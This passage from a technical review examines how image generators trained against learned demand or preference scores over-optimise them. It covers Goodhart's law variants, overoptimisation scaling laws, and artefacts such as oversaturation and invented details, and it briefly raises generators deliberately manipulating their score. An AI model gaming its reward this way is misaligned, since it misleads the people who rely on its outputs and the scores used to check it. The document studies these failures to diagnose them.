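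Liang and colleagues compared the methods at an equal number of generated pictures. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO reached 0.55 on GenEval and group comparison reached 0.59. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DDPO failed to converge on GenEval or text rendering, while group comparison reached 0.96 on GenEval and 0.57 on text rendering. Training with their critic gave slightly higher scores, 0.98 and 0.59. Group comparison gives every step of a picture the same credit, whereas the critic estimates which steps helped.

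Training also changes what the generator makes for prompts outside the training set. Black trained a model on the names of 45 common animals to raise an aesthetic score, and the new style carried over to other animals and to everyday objects. Liu and colleagues trained their model to draw two to four objects, and its accuracy on five or six rose from 13% to 48%. A platform that trains a generator on bedrooms should therefore expect its images of kitchens to change too, even if nobody has fitted a demand function for kitchens.

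### Passing the reward's slope back to the parameters

If the score is differentiable, a developer can train the generator without the trial and error of reinforcement learning. The developer calculates the slope of the score back through the picture and the denoising steps, as when adjusting the noise, but uses it to change the generator's parameters. Reinforcement learning uses only the scores of finished pictures, whereas the slope shows how each pixel would have to change to raise the score. Methods of this kind include DRaFT and AlignProp. Some versions calculate the slope through only part of the denoising process because storing every step for a large model takes a lot of memory.

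The extra information makes training efficient, but it may also make errors in the score easier to exploit. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this idea to earlier researchers, who proposed reinforcement learning as a safer choice. The idea is plausible because a reward model has learned from ordinary pictures, and its slope can point towards a pattern of pixels that no random draw would have produced.

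### Learning from pairs that the score has labelled

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the score only to choose a winner from each pair of pictures. It starts from the solution of the penalised objective, in which each picture's reference probability is multiplied by $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$. Turning that around gives

$$r(x) = \beta \ln\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

The best generator thus implies a score for every picture. DPO puts this implied score into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the generator $p$ to minimise

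$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{p(x_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{p(x_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l)}\right)$$

over pairs of a winner $x_w$ and a loser $x_l$. Diffusion-DPO and D3PO adapt the loss to image models by working with individual denoising steps.

How the analyst labels the pairs affects how strongly DPO pushes the generator towards higher scores. If the analyst labels the higher-scoring picture as preferred only with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives, DPO has the same optimum as the penalised objective. If the analyst always labels the higher-scoring picture as preferred, the loss keeps falling as the generator makes that picture more likely relative to the other. A score difference of 0.01 then has the same effect as a difference of 2, and little except the length of training limits how far the generator shifts.

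### Training only the prompt writer

A developer can also leave the image model unchanged and train a language model to write its prompts. The host types "double bedroom", the language model expands this into a detailed description, the image model draws it, and the picture's score serves as the reward for the description. Any of the methods that need only a score or a winner will work here. *ICG*, by Bian, Zhu and colleagues, takes a related approach to cover images. A multimodal language model condenses an item's title and reference images into vectors, adjusts these for the individual user and feeds them to a diffusion model. Training uses several rewards, including ones for aesthetics and relevance.

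A trained prompt writer can only produce pictures that the original image model would make for some prompt, so the pictures should look normal. The descriptions can still become inaccurate, because nothing in the image model prevents the prompt writer from learning that "floor-to-ceiling windows" raises the score. An analyst can at least notice this by reading the prompts.

### The Utility-Aware loss

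Unlike all of these, Feng and Xie's Utility-Aware Generator uses the demand function to retrain CLIP, places the retrained CLIP inside Flux, and finishes with best-of-N selection.

The ordinary CLIP loss is called InfoNCE. For $N$ matched pictures and texts, the half that looks for the right picture for each text is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\exp\big(s(v_i,t_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(v_k,t_i)/\tau\big)}.$$

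The fraction is the conditional logit that CLIP shares with demand models, so minimising the loss fits that choice model by maximum likelihood.

The choice in this loss is which picture belongs to a caption, not which product a customer bought. *A Deep Learning Approach to Heterogeneous Consumer Aesthetics in Fast Fashion* (2024) applies the same loss to real purchases, comparing the item a shopper bought with others from the same product category. If the comparison covers the whole category, the loss matches the log-likelihood of a standard demand model without a price term. Feng and Xie's training data contain only pictures and their descriptions (7,719 pairs from Amazon and 10,000 from Airbnb), so information about demand has to come from another source.

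It comes from $h(v)$, the part of the fitted demand function that depends on the picture. Feng and Xie replace the similarity in the loss with a utility-aware score,

$$US(v,t) = \alpha\,h(v) + \beta_s\,s(v,t),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_s$ are weights, and $\beta_s$ has nothing to do with the KL weight $\beta$. Starting from the published CLIP parameters, they then train the encoders on the new loss. Their theoretical argument for it is a bound. With $\tau = \beta_s = 1$,

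$$\ln N - L_{UA} \;\le\; I(t,v) + \alpha\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(v_i) - \min_i h(v_i)\right).$$

Here $L_{UA}$ is the new loss and $I(t,v)$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much information a text gives about its picture. The ordinary loss has the same bound without the last term. Feng and Xie take the extra term as a sign that the new loss captures demand as well as meaning, and infer that training benefits from pictures that vary in demand-related quality.

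The bound does not support that reading. An average is never below a minimum, so for positive $\alpha$ the extra term can only raise the ceiling, which does not show that training gets closer to it. The ordinary bound also holds on average for any scoring function, including $US$, so the new bound is a looser version of a known result. The extra term cannot influence what the encoders learn, because the demand coefficients and the training pictures are fixed, which keeps the term constant throughout training.

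### What the encoders learn

Feng and Xie do not work out the similarity that minimises their loss, but a short calculation gives it. Keep $\tau = \beta_s = 1$. For one text $t$, the batch contains one picture from those that go with the text, with distribution $p(v\mid t)$, and $N-1$ pictures from the general pool, with distribution $p(v)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $v_i$ is the match is

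$$\frac{p(v_i\mid t)/p(v_i)}{\sum_{k} p(v_k\mid t)/p(v_k)}.$$

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these. That requires

$$\alpha h(v) + s(v,t) = \ln\frac{p(v\mid t)}{p(v)} + c(t),$$

where $c(t)$ can be anything that depends only on the text, because it cancels. The learned similarity is therefore

$$s(v,t) = \ln\frac{p(v\mid t)}{p(v)} + c(t) - \alpha h(v).$$

The encoders learn to subtract the demand term. If two bedroom photos fit their captions equally well, but $\alpha h$ is 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other, the added term makes the first photo look like a better match for every caption in the batch, including the wrong ones. Training removes this error by lowering the first photo's similarity by 0.2.

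The other half of the loss compares different texts for the same picture. The same $\alpha h(v)$ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels, which leaves the ordinary CLIP loss. Adding any function of the picture to $s$ doesn't change this half, so it can't prevent the subtraction. Changing the temperature or the weights rescales the result but doesn't remove the subtraction.

The calculation assumes encoders flexible enough to represent the optimal similarity, ample data, and training that reaches the minimum of the loss. Feng and Xie fine-tune on a few thousand pairs and use a cosine similarity, which is limited to the range from −1 to 1, so the subtraction is probably incomplete in practice. Still, the loss pushes towards removing demand from the similarity, which is the opposite of the method's purpose.

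Feng and Xie also cover parts of a picture one at a time and map how far its score for the text "high demand" drops. The utility-aware score responds to more of the scene, such as lighting and surrounding furniture, than plain CLIP does. But that score includes $h(v)$ itself, and covering part of a picture changes its measured brightness and colour, so the heatmaps could differ in this way even if the encoders had learned nothing about demand.

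### The encoder swap and the final ranking

Feng and Xie then replace the CLIP encoder in Flux with their own, and write that it evaluates the generated images. In FLUX.1, however, CLIP only processes the prompt. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the model from its source code and found two text encoders, T5 and CLIP. T5 produces a vector for every word or word fragment. CLIP produces a single vector for the whole prompt, which the model adds to the signal representing how far denoising has progressed. The demand term depends on the picture, so there is little reason to expect the text encoder to contain it.

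That single vector also has little influence on the result when the prompt is long. In *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) set the vector to zero in FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of the model. A preference score fell from 6.2 to 4.5 on prompts of 10 tokens (words or word fragments), but barely changed on prompts of 77 tokens, going from 10.3 to 10.4. They also found no effect in FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits existing pictures. Feng and Xie's main task is editing, and their Airbnb instruction is 57 words long.

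It is also unclear which version of Flux they used. They cite Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025), which announces a later version that couples the image model with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral. The announcement does not mention CLIP.

The CLIP vector can steer pictures toward a preference if a developer amplifies it. Starodubcev and colleagues took the difference between the vectors for a desirable and an undesirable description and added a multiple of it to the model's signal. When they did this for aesthetics in FLUX.1 schnell, human judges preferred the look of the steered pictures in 72% of comparisons. Adding the difference between the vectors for high-demand and low-demand pictures might work too, but Feng and Xie's generator doesn't do this.

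Demand affects the output most directly in the last step, when the generator makes several candidates and keeps the one with the highest $US$, a score that includes $h(v)$ explicitly. Feng and Xie don't state the number of candidates, so the strength of the selection is unknown, but choosing from ten would give a KL divergence of at most 1.4. Demand affects this choice only if the subtraction is incomplete. At the exact minimum of the loss, $US$ equals $\ln\big(p(v\mid t)/p(v)\big)$ plus a term that is the same for all candidates, so ranking by it would ignore demand. Ranking by $\alpha h(v)$ plus the similarity from the original CLIP would avoid this problem.

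Feng and Xie's comparisons, including their consumer surveys, use the complete generator, so they don't separate the effect of the swap from that of the ranking. Their Airbnb results do allow a rough check on whether the demand score affected the generator's images at all. The score in those results combines photo attributes with a similarity measure, and applying the regression's coefficients to each model's average attributes gives the photo part alone. In the editing task, that part is 0.301 for the Utility-Aware Generator and 0.303 for unmodified Flux. Calculating from averages introduces errors of a few thousandths, so this difference is too small to measure, and the generator's lead in the full demand score, 0.521 against 0.507, comes from similarity. When the models generated bedrooms from written descriptions, the photo part was 0.307 against 0.296, which accounts for 0.011 of a lead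 of 0.029.

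## Why maximising an imperfect score goes wrong

Any of these methods can raise the occupancy predicted from the host's photo, but whether real bookings rise too depends on why the new picture scores well. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often occur together. Some only make the score too optimistic, while others make the real outcome worse.

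### Selecting on error

The regressional form requires only a noisy score. Suppose each candidate picture has a true quality $X$, the score adds an independent error $Z$, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The analyst sees only $X+Z$ and keeps the picture with the highest sum. That picture probably has high quality, but probably also a positive error. Because $X$ and $Z$ have the same variance, each accounts for half of the winner's score on average.

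The size of the effect follows from the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (Grossmann, 2022) gives 3.24 for 1,000 draws. For 16 draws it is 1.77, half the expected range listed in Quality America's *control chart constants*. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner's expected score is $\sqrt{2}$ times these figures, and its expected quality is half its expected score.

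| Candidates | Expected score of the winner | Expected true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The gap nearly doubles between 16 candidates and 1,000, so the analyst's forecast gets worse. The host's picture still gets better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal quality and error. With $\hat{x}$ for the observed score,

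$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x}-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score means higher expected quality, however noisy the score is. If true quality falls as the score rises, noise alone cannot explain it.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a weak reward model can achieve. JD.com's reward model chose the right picture in 58.6% of pairs. If scores and true appeal were jointly normal, that accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about 0.27 between them. The highest-scoring of 16 pictures would then be expected to be 0.47 standard deviations more appealing than an average picture, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 would be 0.87 more appealing. The real figures are probably somewhat higher, because the click labels used to measure the accuracy were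 noisy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, and its advice is to "just use Bayes". In the example, the analyst would halve every score to estimate quality. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so the analyst would still make the same choices. The correction can change the choice when the error is larger for some pictures than for others. Suppose the records contain few glossy bedrooms, so that the error variance is 3 for a glossy picture and 0.5 for a plain one. A glossy picture that scores 3 has an expected quality of $3/(1+3)=0.75$, while a plain one that scores 2 has an expected quality of $2/(1+0.5)=1.33$. The analyst should choose the plain picture, though it has the lower score.

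The reassuring result also depends on extreme errors being rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected quality of the selected options rises and then levels off. If very large errors are much more common than very high quality, the highest scores mostly come from those errors, and further selection lowers quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty does not prevent this.

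### Leaving the range of the data

In the extremal form, optimisation moves the output to a region where the fitted relationship no longer holds. Suppose brightness changes bookings by $4b-0.5b^2$ per cent, where $b$ is how many steps brighter than average a photo is. Hosts' own photos all lie within one step of the average. Over that range the curved term changes bookings by at most half a percentage point, which would be very hard to detect in noisy booking data, so the analyst fits a straight line with a slope of 4% per step.

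A generator that uses this line will keep brightening. At four steps, the predicted gain is 16% and the true gain is 8%, the most that brightness can achieve. At eight steps, the predicted gain is 32% and the true gain is zero. At ten steps, the predicted gain is 40%, but the host loses 10% of bookings. The analyst could not have seen this in the historical data, because the line fits those photos well. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same problem in machine learning, where developers choose a simple formula because the more complicated terms are small in the data they have.

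They also describe cases in which the relationship between a score and what it stands for changes past some boundary. A wind gauge pushed beyond its design limit may read too low, so a formula linking its readings to storm damage fails in the worst storms. Similarly, a network that learned to rate attractiveness from real photographs may give meaningless ratings to an image that no camera could have taken.

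How soon optimising an imperfect score starts to lower the true reward depends on which outputs the score overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a small exact model that has a short list of possible outputs with known true rewards. The reference model's average true reward is 0.31. One proxy overrates poor outputs that the reference model rarely produces. Optimising the probabilities against that proxy raised the true reward to 0.67, but stronger optimisation lowered it to 0.40. Best-of-N selection reached 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10, the true reward of the single output on which it settled.

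Another proxy in the same model gives its largest overestimate to an output that is already common. Both methods lowered the true reward from the start when they optimised that proxy. The largest gap between proxy and true reward was 0.9 in both cases, so the size of the worst error did not predict which pattern would occur. Restricting the optimisation was not a reliable safeguard either. A method that could adjust the outputs only through one conditioning feature ended at a true reward of 0.60 with the proxy that overrates rare outputs, but at 0.04 with the proxy that overrates a common one. A KL penalty also gives little protection when the overrated output is already common, as with a reference model that already tends to add windows. The analyst should therefore check the score first on the pictures that the image model makes most often.

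### Changing something that is not a cause

Nicer homes tend to have brighter photos, so a travel site that featured the listings with the brightest photos would pick nicer homes on average. But a generator that brightens a photo does not improve the home. Manheim and Garrabrant limit the causal form of Goodhart's law to the second situation, in which someone intervenes on a variable instead of selecting among existing cases.

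Two of their cases apply directly to photos. In the first case, a sunny room produces a bright photo, and a bright photo produces a high prediction. If someone edits the photo, a high score is no longer evidence about the room. In the second, someone changes the measurement itself, like a teacher who alters grades without teaching anything. A generator would be doing this if it learned a pattern of pixels that the attribute software misclassifies as good composition.

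In both cases, the immediate damage may be small. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. A model trained to write longer answers would then score higher without giving better ones, and they would expect this to look like selection on noise in their experiments. The outcome gets worse only if the useless change also does harm. Brightening may do very little, but an invented window clearly does harm, because the guest arrives expecting a view.

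The adversarial form involves people whose goals differ from those of whoever set the score. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with the story, which may be untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Goodhart's own case was partly adversarial, because the banks changed their behaviour. If Airbnb ranked listings by a photo score, hosts would edit their photos to suit it, and the score would become a steadily worse measure of the homes. Guests might also learn to distrust glossy pictures.

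A capable generator could in principle manipulate the score deliberately. Gao and colleagues did not expect this of the models they used in 2022, and they warned that their results may not hold for models that can do it. They used language models of the GPT-3 generation, so their expectation does not extend to current systems.

### Attributes that the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens to things that people care about but the score omits. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of $L$ attributes of the world, but the score depends on only $J<L$ of them. Every attribute has a minimum, and resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. If optimisation settles at a final state, each omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce an omitted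 attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the score counts, and so increase the score.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 16. Optimisation moves resources towards revenue and engagement, and utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. Optimisation continues past this point because the proxy is still rising. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being. Total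 utility is then 14.14, less than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy by any method eventually makes utility fall, even if it rises initially. First, extreme changes in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, which typically happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm.

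For the host, the omitted attribute is whether the picture matches the room. A picture of a dark room can't be both bright and accurate, so a score that rewards brightness and ignores accuracy will lead the generator to make bright, inaccurate pictures. If the room gets plenty of sun, brightness and accuracy don't conflict and the omission does little harm. The theorem also assumes an optimiser that can make every trade that would raise the score, and a lightly trained image model might not find them all.

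Two remedies follow from the model. The first is to have the optimiser leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Every gain in the score is then a gain in utility, provided the score values the counted attributes correctly. This is difficult without a full list of the omitted attributes. The second is to revise the proxy as the world changes, so that it always counts the attributes that matter most. In the recommendation example, people would add diversity and well-being once these mattered as much as revenue and engagement.

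Listing every attribute would not fully solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which the agent's best state can still be the worst one for people. Adding "accuracy" to the Airbnb regression would therefore not be enough if the formula got the weight or shape of accuracy badly wrong.

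### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how these effects add up in language models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score during the optimisation.

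They wrote their results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial language model. With the initial gold score set to zero, the gold score after optimisation followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the proxy. In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines how quickly true quality improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly the improvement fades. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall in $\alpha$ to selection on noise, and most of $\beta$ to answers outside the range of the training data.

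The gain from best-of-N peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The logarithm makes the decline gentler, but reinforcement learning can keep moving away from the initial model for as long as training continues, while best-of-N moves further only if the analyst generates many more candidates.

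The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has less support near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger proxy models and more training data both raised the peak, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make over-optimisation worse, as the peak came at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is no guide to a safe limit for another.

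Collecting new labels during training should delay the fall. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the rounds' distances sum to $d$, splitting the optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$ and the third only $0.41\,\beta d$. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but with diminishing gains.

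### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, where they trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods that replace its logistic loss, IPO with a squared loss and SLiC with a hinge loss. They trained with seven values of the KL weight for each method, then asked GPT-4 how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

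Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models with a loose KL constraint often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and IPO deteriorated less than the other two methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their formula for best-of-N, a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. These results therefore do not establish which of the two is right.

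Rafailov and colleagues argue that this happens because pairs constrain the generator too little. Suppose two photos of a room were compared twice and each won once. DPO's loss is lowest when the generator favours the two photos equally. A generator that makes each of them half the time satisfies this, but so does one that almost always makes a third picture that no one has compared with anything. The training data cannot rule out the second generator. Among models of the same size, accuracy on the pairs had no clear relationship to the quality of their summaries.

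### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}.$$

Their theory treats the quality of each possible response as an independent normal draw with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. The gain $\Delta$ is the expected quality of the chosen response minus $\mu$, and the theorem is that

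$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain separately by the KL budget and by the data.

1. The reference model chooses without knowing the qualities, so the quality of its choice is an ordinary normal draw. A standard inequality limits how much any average can change when a distribution moves by a KL divergence of $K$. Applied here, it gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every $t>0$. The best choice of $t$ is $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
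2. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about any other response, whose expected quality is therefore still $\mu$. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew their exact qualities could only pick the best of them. The expected maximum of $n$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean, which leads to the limit $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

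Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can get close to this ceiling by comparing every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their full ranking, and then picking the best of a random subset small enough to stay within the KL budget. The gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling when $M$ and $K$ are large. The same rate holds when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model.

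With $p=1$, the ceiling is 4.45 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons and 5.39 for a million, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only about a fifth.

The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design on a larger scale. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and made 300 pairs of responses for each. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, applied best-of-N selection, and recorded the highest true gain at any $N$. They repeated the analysis by reweighting the same responses to approximate the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

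Across all the settings, the formula $a+b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 48 to 57%, and growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ explained 72 to 80%. The formula still fitted well when noise changed about a third of the labels, but for the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range of $M$, so the experiment is strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data but weaker evidence for the exact square root.

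In practice, the KL budget should grow in proportion to $\ln M$. A smaller budget wastes some of what the data could support, and a larger one lets the generator increasingly exploit the proxy's mistakes. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds 2.3 to $\ln M$, which justifies raising the KL budget by between 1.2 and 2.3, depending on whether one uses the ceiling or the construction that approaches it. For best-of-N selection, this means between three and ten times as many candidates. Because $p$ is unknown for real tasks, the rule gives only the rate of growth, and the developer still has to find a starting budget by testing.

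The theorem also predicts that expected quality will level off rather than fall. In the construction, the proxy equals the expected quality given the data, so optimising the proxy further can waste effort but cannot lower expected quality. A neural network fitted to the same comparisons has no such guarantee.

A model produced all the labels in the experiment. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences, and with generators trained against the proxy, to future work. Their law also covers only the error from having too few comparisons of the right kind. Even if JD.com collected ten times as many click pairs, its reward model would still estimate clicks rather than sales.

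## What over-optimised images look like

Gao and colleagues could see the true quality of their language model's answers fall because they had built a "gold" model to measure it. Researchers who train image generators rarely have such a model, so they inspect the images and track held-out scores, which are quality scores not used in training. Similar defects appear in many of these studies.

### Recurring defects

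*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists oversaturated colours, artificial textures and fine grid patterns among the common defects of over-optimised images. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found a similar effect on colour in virtual try-on, where a model dresses a person in a garment from a reference photo. Training on a single overall quality score raised saturation and contrast, so the pictures were striking but might no longer match the real garment. Training on a list of pass/fail criteria instead blurred the fabric, probably because smooth fabric has no fine pattern that the model could get wrong.

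The garish colours in over-optimised images probably arise because training pushes the images outside the range of the preference data. If people comparing ordinary photos choose the more vivid one slightly more often, a model fitted to their choices may keep giving higher scores to more vivid pictures, even beyond the most vivid ones the raters saw.

Over-optimised images also commonly lack variety. Pictures for different prompts share the same style, colours or layout, because a look that raises the score for a bedroom usually raises it for a kitchen too. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes much of this to training methods that compute one reward for the finished picture and apply it to every denoising step. The model can then learn shortcuts, such as repeated structures, that are rewarded at each step.

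Some defects change what the picture shows. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, fitted a reward model to about 800,000 pairs of images. It scores the compressed representation the generator works in, called the latent, instead of the finished pixels. At step 780, late in a reinforcement learning run, the generator was adding people not mentioned in the prompt. It also drifted towards anime or illustration when the prompt did not ask for a photograph. The researchers noticed that the reward model tended to give higher scores to pictures with people in them. Perhaps such pictures had won more comparisons for other reasons, which would be another case of confounding.

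Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, saw a drift in the opposite direction, so the direction depends on the reward model. Their reward models pushed generators towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon, and some encouraged garbled text that nobody had requested. The team fitted its own reward model to about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of AI models. When they trained FLUX.2-dev with that model as the only reward, the score kept rising while actual quality soon levelled off and then fell. The same happened with PickScore, a public preference model.

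Excessive realism, unlike garbled text, is hard to judge from a single picture. Ban and colleagues therefore compared each picture with one that the untrained generator had made from the same prompt. The host's invented window is a similar case, since nothing in the new picture shows that it is false.

### The same model trained on different scores

Hong and colleagues published the most systematic comparison in January 2026. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that draws a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training used reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps on a single set of prompts, with one of four rewards:

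- HPS (Human Preference Score), a version of CLIP that its developers fine-tuned on people's choices between images
- GDino (Grounding DINO), an object detector, which checks whether the objects in the prompt appear in the picture
- ORM, a multimodal language model that its developers fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and GDino together

The researchers tracked eight scores during training. Models trained on GDino or ORM improved steadily on their own reward, but their scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. The model trained on HPS improved on HPS and aesthetics but became worse at drawing the right objects in the right places, and its scores collapsed shortly after step 1,200. The combined reward gave smaller but steadier gains. Three of the eight scores, including PickScore, did not rise consistently under any reward.

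The images are consistent with these numbers. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and unrealistic, oversaturated colours, and adding GDino did not fix this because most of the gain still came from HPS. GDino and ORM produced simple scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism. All four rewards also led to structural errors, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

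To see why no reward prevented the damage, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artefacts. The table shows how often each score ranked the clean picture higher.

| Score | Clean picture higher | Tie | Damaged picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score (visual appeal) | 84 | 0 | 118 |
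| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| GDino (object detection) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM (match with prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward (quality and match) | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward (artefacts) | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS picked the undamaged picture only slightly more often than chance. The Aesthetic Score was higher for the damaged picture more often than chance would easily explain, so optimising it may make artefacts more common. GDino and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score, but when their scores differed, the undamaged picture mostly scored higher. An object detector that recognises a tennis racket won't necessarily give it a lower score for a bent frame.

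The last row shows the researchers' own remedy. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts, and used the probability of the answer "no" as a reward. Software repeatedly rewrote the question until the answers fitted the labels on about 200 example pictures. One resulting version includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

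They then added this reward to each of the four setups and tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades the pictures. These are the grades for realism.

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
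| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

On the smaller model, every reward raised realism even without ArtifactReward, so the defects appeared alongside real improvement. The larger model was better to begin with, and HPS lowered its realism while raising its aesthetic grade from 0.553 to 0.653. Training on a crude score may improve a weak generator and harm a stronger one, though two models are too few to establish this.

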